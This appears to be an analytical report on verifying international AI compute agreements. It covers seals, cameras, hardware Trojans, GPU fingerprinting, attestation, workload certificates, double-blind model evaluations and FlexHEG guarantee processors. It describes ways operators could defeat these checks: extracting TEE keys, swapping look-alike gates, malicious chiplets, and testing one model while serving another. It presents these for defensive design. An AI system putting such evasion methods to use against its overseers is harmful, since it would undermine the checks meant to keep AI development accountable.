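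DDRop shows how thorough the monitoring must be. The device is a compact board that someone can install in minutes, so a camera that covers an aisle only some of the time could easily miss the installation. Inspectors also have to look inside each server before they seal it, or the seal may protect a device already there.

### What happens when something breaks

Large data centres need constant repairs, and a repair looks a lot like tampering. Suppose 5% of the accelerators in a 10,000-accelerator data centre fail each year. That is 500 repairs a year, or about ten a week.

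| Measure | In use today | Not yet in use for AI verification | When hardware fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that responds to tampering | Small cryptographic processors | Enclosures for accelerators | Replace the whole unit, or include spares from the start |
| Enclosure that forms a key from its walls | Similar keys inside chips | Key-forming walls around accelerators | Replace the unit and register a new key |
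| Seals with unique patterns | Nuclear materials | Seals on AI servers | Check the old seal, watch the repair, apply and photograph a new seal |
| Cameras and other sensors | Ordinary security cameras | Systems run jointly with a verifier | Record the repair and compare it with the work order |
| Monitored entrances | Arms control | Entrances to AI data centres | Check each part in and out |

Sealed enclosures have the biggest problem with repairs, because opening one defeats its purpose. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing within a year, an enclosure around eight of them has about a 34% chance of at least one failure in that time, and a rack of 72 has over a 97% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that the rack can keep working after a few have failed. This suits NVIDIA's NVL72, where all the accelerators connect through central switches. It suits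 Google's TPUs less well, because they are linked in a grid where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

Ordinary repairs are possible with seals and cameras, but someone trustworthy has to supervise them. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to do most of their work when they first verify the hardware. Inspectors would return for random checks and inspections demanded at short notice, and whenever the operator wants to replace or reconfigure equipment. If ten accelerators failed each week, the operator could have them all replaced during a weekly visit. On average, about five would then be out of use at any time, a small loss for a data centre of this size.

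### Tamper evidence or tamper-proof chips?

Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the grounds that even a state can't afford to alter thousands of chips. He places well-funded non-governmental groups between companies and states, and these groups can carry out some physical attacks on selected chips. Protection against companies and these groups only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance, while protection against states needs to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

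Some proposals require more than tamper evidence, because an off-switch in a chip, or a licence that the chip enforces itself, has to keep working even when the owner openly tries to remove it. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what accelerators have done, so they differ from Ansari mainly over promises about the future. A state that leaves an agreement no longer cares whether inspectors find broken seals, so it could open every server and keep 10,000 working accelerators.

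The value of tamper evidence in that case depends on how soon others learn of the breach. At the speeds assumed earlier, the declared data centre needs about 29 days to reach the EU's compute threshold. If a live camera reveals the breach on the first day, other governments have about four weeks to respond before the training run reaches the threshold. If they rely on seals that inspectors check every three months, the run may finish before anyone discovers the breach.

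TEE.fail and DDRop weaken part of Ansari's argument. He assumes that physical attacks by states don't scale, which still seems right for altering the circuits of accelerators. But DDRop devices cost under $200 each, so one for every server would cost less than $250,000, a tiny fraction of the price of 10,000 accelerators. Cost alone won't deter an operator from attacking its host processors, so the agreement has to rely on a high chance of detection. Seals and cameras won't detect an operator extracting a key through software, as Shen and Qin did, so the verifier also has to reject processors with known flaws that allow this.

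Tamper-proof chips would solve some of these problems, but it is uncertain when they will be ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features on chips, followed by four more years to deploy them widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware could displace older ones in frontier development after 3.7 to 7.9 years. Many states would also object to chips that a foreign government could help to switch off, and Ansari considers this objection a greater obstacle to remote disablement than the engineering.

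Inspection isn't fully ready either. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but he cites a four-level framework for AI audits in which the highest levels, including short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are considered not yet feasible. Even so, the basic parts of a tamper-evident system already exist, and inspectors could add seals and cameras to accelerators that are already installed. Tamper evidence is therefore the better choice for now for verifying what the 10,000 accelerators are and what they have done, although it can't guarantee what the operator will do after it stops cooperating with inspectors.

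## How can anyone know that a chip was built as designed?

Seals and cameras can show that nobody has opened an accelerator since inspectors examined it, but not whether someone tampered with it earlier. A hardware Trojan is a small, deliberate change to a chip's circuits that gives an attacker a hidden ability, such as reading secret keys or switching the chip off.

Attestation can't rule out a Trojan, because an altered chip still has its certified private key. Suppose a Trojan makes the circuit that hashes firmware return the approved version's hash for one particular modified version. The chip then signs a false measurement with its genuine key. The certificate chain, signature and nonce all pass the verifier's checks, and the measurement matches the reference values.

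The change can be tiny. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) took a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and replaced two logic gates with gates that do the opposite. The circuit that decides whether a program has permission for an operation then always allowed it. On such a chip, any program could get round the firmware checks at start-up and read keys from protected memory. The researchers changed only the layout files and didn't have the chip made.

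### From the design file to the loading dock

NVIDIA designs its GPUs, but other companies manufacture the chips, make the memory and assemble the boards. An outsider checking whether the 10,000 declared accelerators match their design has to consider each stage.

| Stage | What someone could change | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design's source code, circuit blocks bought from other companies, the design software | Independent review of the design |
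| Hand-off to the factory | The layout file or the masks that print it | A signed hash of the final layout; images of finished chips |
| Fabrication | Gates, wiring or the chemistry of single transistors | Electrical tests; images of sample chips |
| Packaging | Memory, other dies or the layer that connects them | X-rays; an identity check on each die |
| Board assembly | Components, or the firmware in memory chips | Comparison with a reference board; reading the memory directly |
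| Delivery | Whole accelerators | Seals, custody records, keys and fingerprints recorded at the factory |

A Trojan added at the design stage is the hardest to find later, because the finished chip matches its design file. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the design is free of Trojans when it leaves the designer. They concentrate on the hand-off, where an attacker could intercept the layout file, break into the factory's file storage or work at the factory. One person with access to the files would be enough. If the designer signs a hash of the final layout and the factory checks it before making the masks, both will notice any change made in transit, but the hash doesn't protect against the factory itself.

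Packaging now matters more than it used to. A modern accelerator is several pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, on a shared base layer called an interposer, which carries signals between them. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, review what one malicious chiplet could do to the others. It could read, forge, alter or divert their messages. It could also abuse cache coherence, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent:

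1. The malicious chiplet watches the traffic and picks a memory address that it has no permission to use.
2. It requests exclusive ownership of that address, which makes the other chiplets discard their copies.
3. It collects their acknowledgements.
4. It writes its own value to main memory.

Every message follows the rules, so the system detects nothing unusual. Putting a root of trust on a separate chiplet doesn't solve this, because it can check only the traffic that reaches it, and an untrustworthy factory could have altered it too. Williams and colleagues would put the protection in the interposer, which all the traffic has to cross, and circuits there would check each request against a list of permissions. In a 64-core test system, this slowed programs by about 4% on average.

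The threat is partly a future one. Williams and colleagues note that in nearly all current products one company designs the chiplets and another makes them, but they expect more suppliers to become involved. Their solution depends on a trusted domestic factory making the interposer, which would reassure the country where the factory is but not a rival state that buys the chips.

Attacking board assembly or delivery takes less expertise. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang recalls opening a set of memory cards all labelled as the same Kingston product. Their contents varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs. Attackers could also divert chips before a security component is added. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne point out that this is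 harder if the component is part of the accelerator's main chip, because the same mask then prints both.

### Electrical tests and electron microscopes

Factories test every chip by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with those the design predicts. This works well for finding accidental defects, but a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a machine trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

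The two-gate back door in Ibex has no trigger, so a tester could find it by having an ordinary program try to read protected memory on the finished chip, if anyone thought to run this test. Dorschel and colleagues say that adding a trigger would require altering many more gates.

An examiner can also look at the circuits, usually by grinding or etching a chip down to its lowest layers, photographing them with a scanning electron microscope and comparing the images with the design file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a Bochum team that included Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker tested this method for a paper at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They had four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the original design files. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so a colleague, Thorben Moos, made small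 changes to the design files instead. The others then searched for differences between the chips and the altered files without knowing what had changed or where.

Their software found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. It also wrongly flagged about 500 gates out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. At the same rate, a chip with a billion gates would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

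The team hoped that a cleaner laboratory and better microscopes would fix the misses at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images, comparing gates by the positions of their vias, the small metal connections between layers. They combined up to 50 images of each type of gate to remove noise, and found every change in the original test. But when they compared all the gates that an attacker could swap without disturbing the layout, some pairs were impossible to tell apart. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. Most were opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

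The 2023 detection rate therefore overstates how often a skilled attacker's changes would be caught. The changes in that test were more or less random, but an attacker who knows the look-alike pairs would use only those. Sharper images of the same layers might not help, because the gates look the same. Microscopy that shows doping, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour, could distinguish some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

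The easier solution is to leave the look-alike gates out of the design. Once engineers know which pairs of gates an examiner can't tell apart, they can stop the design software from using them, with little effect on the chip's area or speed. This has to happen before manufacture, so it can't help with the 10,000 accelerators already in the building.

These results are difficult to apply to AI chips. Both studies stop at 28 nanometres, while the H100 uses a process that its maker, TSMC, classes as 4 nanometres. Smaller features probably make the job harder, but the trend isn't consistent. When Dorschel and colleagues also counted gates that were very similar but still distinguishable, the 40-nanometre chip had the fewest of the four. The method also destroys whatever it examines, so its results apply only to a sample, not to the chip in use.

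### Looking through the back of the chip

Huang wanted a method that leaves the chip working and on its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary digital cameras can detect a little light in that range. Huang removed the infrared filter from a camera, shone 1,070-nanometre light through the back of a chip and photographed the reflection from the lowest layer of metal. Laboratories had done similar work with equipment costing about a million dollars.

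Huang's photographs clearly show memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of logic. They don't show individual gates, because a gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall and each pixel in the sharpest image covers about 1.1 micrometres. On a more modern chip, he thinks the method could still measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns. It would probably reveal an extra processor, but not two swapped gates.

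Huang therefore combines infrared inspection with self-tests, in which a chip checks its own logic. A Trojan can defeat a self-test used alone by including extra circuits that supply the right answers. He would make the test depend on data that builds up while the chip does its normal work. To fake the result, the Trojan would have to store that data too, and each extra bit takes a storage cell and a handful of gates. With enough data, the extra circuits become large enough to show up in the infrared image. He estimates that a few bits are enough at 28 nanometres and that smaller processes need more.

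Combining infrared imaging with testing makes it harder for an attacker to hide a change. Infrared doesn't reveal two swapped gates, but a good test can catch them because they always function incorrectly. A Trojan designed to pass tests needs more circuitry, which is easier to see. Changes in doping alone are still a problem because neither infrared nor ordinary electron microscopy shows them.

Huang photographed a touchscreen controller and a 55-nanometre processor, which are much simpler than an AI accelerator. In large GPUs, the back of the silicon is usually against the cooler, so an inspector would have to remove the cooler first. The metal mesh of the protective enclosures described earlier would also obstruct the camera if it covered the chip. Huang intends his method for security chips whose owners trust nobody else, not even the manufacturer, and it seems better suited to those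 than to whole accelerators.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) could let an enclosure form a key from its walls, but they are more often used inside chips. One kind of circuit races two signals along identical-looking paths, records which arrives first, and repeats this with many pairs of paths. Tiny differences in the transistors and wires determine which signal arrives first, so even the manufacturer can't choose the result. But the same pair of paths doesn't always give the same result. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and ageing among the causes of flipped bits.

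Software can measure similar differences on GPUs without a special circuit for it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through a cloud service. Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks compete to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies between GPUs, and the list of values they read is the fingerprint. A number sent by the verifier changes which threads compete and how long they wait, so an operator can't reuse an old answer.

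Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two such numbers. They stored eight of the runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. One run, which takes about 2.9 seconds, identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the 100% figure extends down to 98.5%, and at that rate there would be 150 wrong matches among 10,000 accelerators. A larger collection also contains more similar fingerprints, which makes wrong matches more likely. Tee and Happel haven't tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts or changes in temperature. They also haven't shown that an attacker couldn't simulate a GPU well enough to fake its fingerprint.

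*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) uses a different signal, the time each of a GPU's 142 processing blocks takes to fetch data from a shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their patterns across the blocks differed by about 12 cycles, against measurement noise of less than 0.01. A classifier told them apart every time, and an hour at full load didn't change the patterns. The evidence for Blackwell is weaker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports stable fingerprints under heavy load, but its two GPUs were different products, so it doesn't show that the method can separate two of the same model. A fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues derive from rounding errors identifies only the model, so it could expose a cheaper GPU with a false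 label but not the swap of one H100 for another.

A fingerprint shows that a chip is the one somebody registered, not that it matches its design, because a chip with a Trojan has a fingerprint too. Fingerprints are therefore most useful for the delivery stage and as a backup for keys that an operator might extract. They could also support infrared inspection. Huang worries that someone could replace a chip between inspection and use, and a fingerprint taken during the inspection would let the owner recognise the chip later.

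### When neither side trusts the manufacturer

Suppose the 10,000 accelerators belong to one state, a rival state wants to inspect them, and neither trusts the company that made them. On current evidence, examining the accelerators can't establish whether the chips were built as designed, because they are too complex and their designs are secret. The two states can instead try to agree on something much simpler.

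An open root of trust is one candidate. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners launched in 2019, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into a larger chip. Anyone can review either design for back doors, which deals with the first row of the table above but not the others. OpenTitan uses the Ibex core, and Dorschel and colleagues put their two-gate back door in that core without changing the published source code.

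A separate chip suits two distrustful states better than a block inside the accelerator, because they can have it made on an older process and cut it open without destroying an expensive GPU. In the reanalysis by Dorschel and colleagues, the 65-nanometre chip was the only one with no indistinguishable gates, but because of poor images their method still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest a middle option, a dedicated block in the accelerator whose design is published while the rest stays secret. This block would be easier to audit than functions spread across the whole chip, but an examiner would still have to find and image it on an advanced chip.

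Harack and colleagues favour building new hardware. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification devices installed in data centres with a separate data centre that both states have verified. This separate data centre could run checks on secret data without revealing it. They think the scheme could work within a few years if states make a serious effort. Both sides must accept the devices before it matters how such simple hardware can monitor untrusted accelerators.

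Inspecting a random sample can help. Suppose the two states agree on a design and order 1,500 devices, one for each of the 1,250 servers and 250 to take apart. After delivery, each state picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Once they have exchanged hashes, they reveal the numbers and use the sum to choose the 250. Neither state can steer the choice, and whoever made the devices couldn't have known which ones would go to a laboratory. Each state then dismantles half of the 250 in its own laboratory and compares them with the agreed design.

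If someone has altered 15 of the 1,500 devices, the chance that none of them is selected is about 6%. A single altered device would escape selection 83% of the time, so the system shouldn't depend on any one device. A Trojan in the masks would be in all 1,500, and dismantling one device could expose it if the change is visible. The same procedure would be very expensive for accelerators, and the examiners would have no agreed design to compare them with.

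Arms control inspectors have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would show this also reveal secrets about its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only a green or red light. The host must certify that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must authenticate it by checking that the light depends on a true measurement. Britain and Norway built a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007.

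Each side has reason to distrust a device supplied by the other, because the inspector's may contain a hidden transmitter and the host's may be rigged to always show a green light. Once the device has been near a warhead, the host won't let it leave, because its memory may contain secrets. The inspector therefore has to finish examining it beforehand or take apart an identical copy that has never been used, which is another reason to choose the device at random from a larger batch.

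The division of labour could be the same for AI hardware, though the host would worry about model weights and the inspector about hidden training runs. The main difference is that a radiation detector handles a slow, simple signal, whereas a device in a data centre may have to process enormous amounts of traffic, so it is harder to keep the data-centre device simple enough to examine.

### The dispute over the H20

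In 2025, China's government publicly questioned whether it could trust an American accelerator, NVIDIA's H20. NVIDIA designed this GPU for the Chinese market. The US restricted its sale in April and promised in July to allow it again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the chip and asked for supporting documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator mentioned US lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

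NVIDIA replied within a day that its products have no back doors for remote access or control, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that GPUs shouldn't have such features. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had nonetheless sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

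In December 2025, President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China a better chip, the H200. In January 2026, China limited purchases to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about the motive, suggesting security concerns, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. Later in 2026, NVIDIA was still selling only small numbers of H200s there, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The H200s also have to travel from Taiwan through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff, which adds a stop where a buyer who fears American tampering would least want one.

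The accusation would have been easier to prove than to disprove. If the regulator had shown an H20 switching off on a remote command, and an outside laboratory had repeated the test, the dispute would have ended. The statement that TRT World quotes at length describes no such test and identifies no circuit or firmware. US lawmakers' proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already has it.

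NVIDIA couldn't have proved that no H20 contains a hidden function, but it could have offered evidence to support its denial. A laboratory acceptable to both sides could have reviewed the firmware's source code and used a reproducible build to check that it matched the firmware on chips China had already bought. This would have covered the most likely place for a shutdown command or location reporting, since firmware is much easier to change than circuits. Chinese engineers could also have run H20s on an isolated network and recorded everything the chips sent, which would have exposed regular location reports but not a function that activates only on a secret signal.

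The circuits would have been the hardest part to check. China could have picked H20s at random from its own stock and dismantled them, but without NVIDIA's layout files it would have had nothing to compare the images with. NVIDIA has strong reasons not to give those files to a country that is trying to replace its products, and US export controls might forbid it. Even with the files, China would have had to image a chip far denser than any in the published tests. A firmware review and an isolated network would therefore have provided the best evidence available in 2025. They could have made a back door much less plausible, but a government that suspected NVIDIA's circuits would still have had grounds to keep the H20 out of its most sensitive systems.

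## How does proof of hardware integrity become proof of compliance?

Genuine accelerators with approved firmware produce the same attestation reports whether they train a permitted model or a forbidden one. To judge compliance, a regulator also needs evidence of what the chips computed.

A workload certificate can supply evidence of compliance. It is a signed record that links a program, its inputs and its output to the hardware that ran it. The certificate can contain hashes in place of the model and data, so the regulator doesn't have to see either.

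### From an attested server to a certificate

Producing and checking a certificate takes six steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and checks the attestation reports of the host processor and the accelerators.
2. Software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes the program before running it.
3. The same software hashes the inputs, such as a model and a set of test questions, which commits the operator to them.
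4. The program runs inside the TEE, where the operator's other software can't interfere with it.
5. The TEE's software hashes the output and signs all the hashes together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the contents of the certificate with a rule.

In simplified form, step 5 produces:

certificate = sign(TEE's key, nonce || H(program) || H(inputs) || H(output))

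The signing key has to belong to the TEE that the verifier checked in step 1. Otherwise, an operator could combine a good attestation report from one machine with a signature from another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in which the TEE creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation report. Inputs that outsiders could guess need to be hashed together with a random number, so that no one can identify them by hashing every likely value and looking for a match.

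Step 2 is necessary because the host processor's report normally covers only the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for Intel processors and NVIDIA H200 GPUs, deals with this by attesting the virtual machine and the AI application separately. Its developers claim this barely slows language models.

As with firmware, someone the regulator trusts has to read the program before its hash goes on an approved list. This is harder for training code, because developers change it constantly and could write it to hide its purpose. Baker and colleagues include checking deliberately obscured workload code among the problems that still need research.

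### Testing one model and serving another

A regulator might want proof that the model now being served is the one that passed a particular safety test. The operator can prove this with two kinds of certificate that contain the same model hash. The first comes from the test, and might contain model hash 8c41, test hash 27f0 and a score of 96%. The second comes from each server that answers customers' questions, and contains the hash of the model that the server loaded. If this is also 8c41, customers are getting the tested model. Even one more step of training after the test would have changed the hash.

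Each part of the proof prevents a particular kind of cheating:

| Part of the proof | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| Attestation of the hardware and the TEE's software | Invent a score on an ordinary computer and sign it |
| Hash of the test questions and marking program | Use easier questions, or a marking program that passes everything |
| Hash of the tested model | Test a safer model |
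| One signature over the model, test and score | Attach a good score to a different model |
| Public log of every test started | Repeat the test until the model passes, and hide the failures |
| Pass mark and list of approved tests | Present a genuine certificate for a failed or outdated test |
| Hash of the model that each server loads | Pass the test with one model and serve another |
| Hash of the filters and standing instructions in use | Serve the tested model without its safeguards |
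| Signature on each answer | Send customers' questions to a machine outside the proof |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise requires the code and weights in use to be the same as those tested. This is demanding in a large data centre. If the operator uses 750 of its 1,250 servers to handle customer requests, all 750 have to check the model every time they load it. Each update changes the model's hash, so the updated model has to be tested again.

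Somebody also has to check the signatures on the answers. A regulator could pose as an ordinary customer and check a random sample, as long as the operator can't recognise its questions. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* estimated that certificates for individual outputs need roughly five to ten years of research and development, and found no vendor selling them.

### Trials from AICert to Gemini

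In 2023, the company Mithril Security announced an early version of this idea, AICert, which used a TPM to link a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne describe later work on training records by Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded afterwards. To check the record, an auditor needs detailed logs of all the software and data, so the basic version reveals a great deal about the model.

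*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps this material secret and covers both testing and serving. The model's owner and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation. The owner then sends the TEE the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs them in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops their code from altering earlier measurements. It releases a single overall score and publishes, in a public log, a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and test.

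A second TEE serves the model. It downloads the statement and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. It then signs each answer together with the customer's question, the model's hash and the test score. A customer who gets a harmful answer could later use this signature to show a regulator that the test had missed something.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It ran on CPUs instead of GPUs, so they chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed its weights to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU. At the prototype's speed, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes.

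The paper's headline cost, 21.7 times that of a GPU, is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the factor to as little as five. The Blackwell measurements described earlier suggest it could now be much lower for a model that fits in one server.

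Compression also weakens the proof. The system lets an owner test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a certificate showing that the compressed model came from the full one. But the two can behave differently. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the GPU version 58.9%, though the two set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. Testing a weaker version could falsely reassure a regulator who wants to know whether a model has dangerous abilities, so the regulator should insist on a test of the exact version that the operator serves.

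Other trials have focused on keeping both sides' material secret. Evaluators worry that a developer will train its model on their questions, which would make the score meaningless, while developers don't want to hand over their weights. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, with public stand-ins for the secret material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

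Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the code. The evaluators could also see the model's full architecture, which a company with a secret model would probably not allow.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 with a trial that used a proprietary model and unpublished tests. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation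 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

The model ran on an H100 in Google's cloud, and the TEE ran code only after both sides had approved it. Trask and colleagues also describe how each side can hide part of its code from the other. The TEE restricts the hidden parts to an approved list of basic operations that can't send data out, such as adding two arrays of numbers, so an evaluator can approve code that it can't fully read.

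Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break this protection, but the physical attacks described earlier suggest that a provider might not need the manufacturer's help. In this trial, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model under test. The risk that the provider could break the protection alone may be acceptable in a voluntary test between partners, but not if a regulator suspects the operator of cheating. The procedure also ends when the TEE shuts down, so to prove that the public is using the tested Gemini model, Google would have to add the serving half of the proof.

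### A second processor beside the accelerator

An operator can avoid all these checks by doing forbidden work outside the TEE. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to prevent this by attaching the checks to the accelerator. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip, the guarantee processor, that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. David Dalrymple originally proposed the idea, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a set of reports on it.

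For a limit on training operations, the system could work like this:

1. The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator, and may also read its memory.
2. It works out how many operations the accelerator has performed, and checks the figure by repeating a small part of the work.
3. It exchanges encrypted, signed messages with the other guarantee processors, so that 10,000 of them can add up their counts.
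4. It signs a certificate that the total is below the limit, without revealing the total.
5. If its rules allow enforcement, it blocks the accelerator when the total reaches the limit.

The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the accelerator. A Blackwell GPU has 192 processing blocks, so repeating the work of one block takes about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. Because the guarantee processor is also simpler, its designers could publish the whole design without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets. For states that distrust every manufacturer, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different companies and acting on the majority result.

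They compare four ways of adding the checks:

| Where the checks run | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the accelerator's chip or board | Best access to data, and hardest to bypass | Needs the manufacturer's help and can't reach existing accelerators |
| A replacement network card, management module or extra card | Works with existing accelerators, and other companies can build it | Easier to disconnect from the accelerator |
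| New firmware on processors already in the accelerator | No new parts | The manufacturer has to sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit the chip |
| Software on the host processor, inside a TEE | Quickest to introduce | The operator can run other software instead |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years given earlier applies to the first option, counting from when a manufacturer begins work. It includes one to four years to add the circuits to every leading design and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones.

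Replacing the network card may be a promising way to retrofit existing servers. All traffic between servers passes through these cards, and Amazon already installs its own in NVIDIA's systems. The replacement would have to handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Adding a separate card that reads the accelerator's memory is less convenient, because NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from accessing that memory directly.

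In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that engineers could probably design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The prototype they mention in their April 2025 report only measures power use, which is far simpler than inspecting an accelerator's traffic. They also set rough limits on the cost increase developers would tolerate: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

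### Who can change the rules?

AI methods change quickly, so a guarantee processor with fixed rules would soon be out of date. In the FlexHEG design, the processor can be updated, but it accepts new rules only if enough of the designated parties have signed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows the required signers to range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Different kinds of update could need different signatures.

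If an agreement among five states required four signatures for every update, any four states could impose a rule on the fifth, and any two could block a change the other three wanted, including a security fix. A higher quorum protects each state from unwanted rules but makes urgent fixes harder to approve. Updates could also change the approval rules themselves, so the parties might demand unanimity for such updates.

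The same report suggests that guarantee processors could require an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrives. This would keep security fixes current, but would also give much more power to parties that refuse to sign. In the example, two of the five states could shut down every accelerator within three months by approving no updates. The parties could avoid this by keeping the old rules in force when they can't agree on new ones, but known flaws might then go unrepaired.

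### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A reporting chip produces evidence but keeps working whatever the evidence shows, while a refusing chip stops work that breaks its rules. Refusal doesn't always need a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would keep an accelerator running only with occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator, who could withhold it if the operator's reports showed a violation.

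The case for refusal is that reporting works only if somebody can act on the report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that punishment may not deter some actors, such as terrorist groups that don't care about it and powerful states that can resist it. Refusal would also stop a forbidden training run before it finished, without waiting for governments to agree on a response.

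As the H20 dispute suggests, many states would object to chips that a foreign government could help to disable. Requiring signatures from several states would prevent any state from disabling the chips alone. The FlexHEG reports also discuss a category of work that the rules could never forbid, which would assure owners that their chips would keep some value. Neither safeguard would help a country much if it buys the chips but has no say in the rules.

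A hacker who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the guarantee processor might also be able to stop all 10,000 accelerators at once. Keeping the keys in several countries would make theft harder. The FlexHEG design separates the guarantee processor from the mechanism that permanently destroys a chip after tampering, so that nobody can destroy chips remotely, though a hacker might still stop them temporarily.

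Mistakes do more harm when a chip can refuse, because a false refusal can interrupt a training run, whereas a false report wastes an inspector's time. If each of the 10,000 accelerators wrongly stopped once every ten years, the data centre would have about 1,000 stoppages a year, or nearly three a day. The designers could require a person to confirm each violation before the chip stops. This would prevent many mistakes but lose some of the speed that makes refusal attractive.

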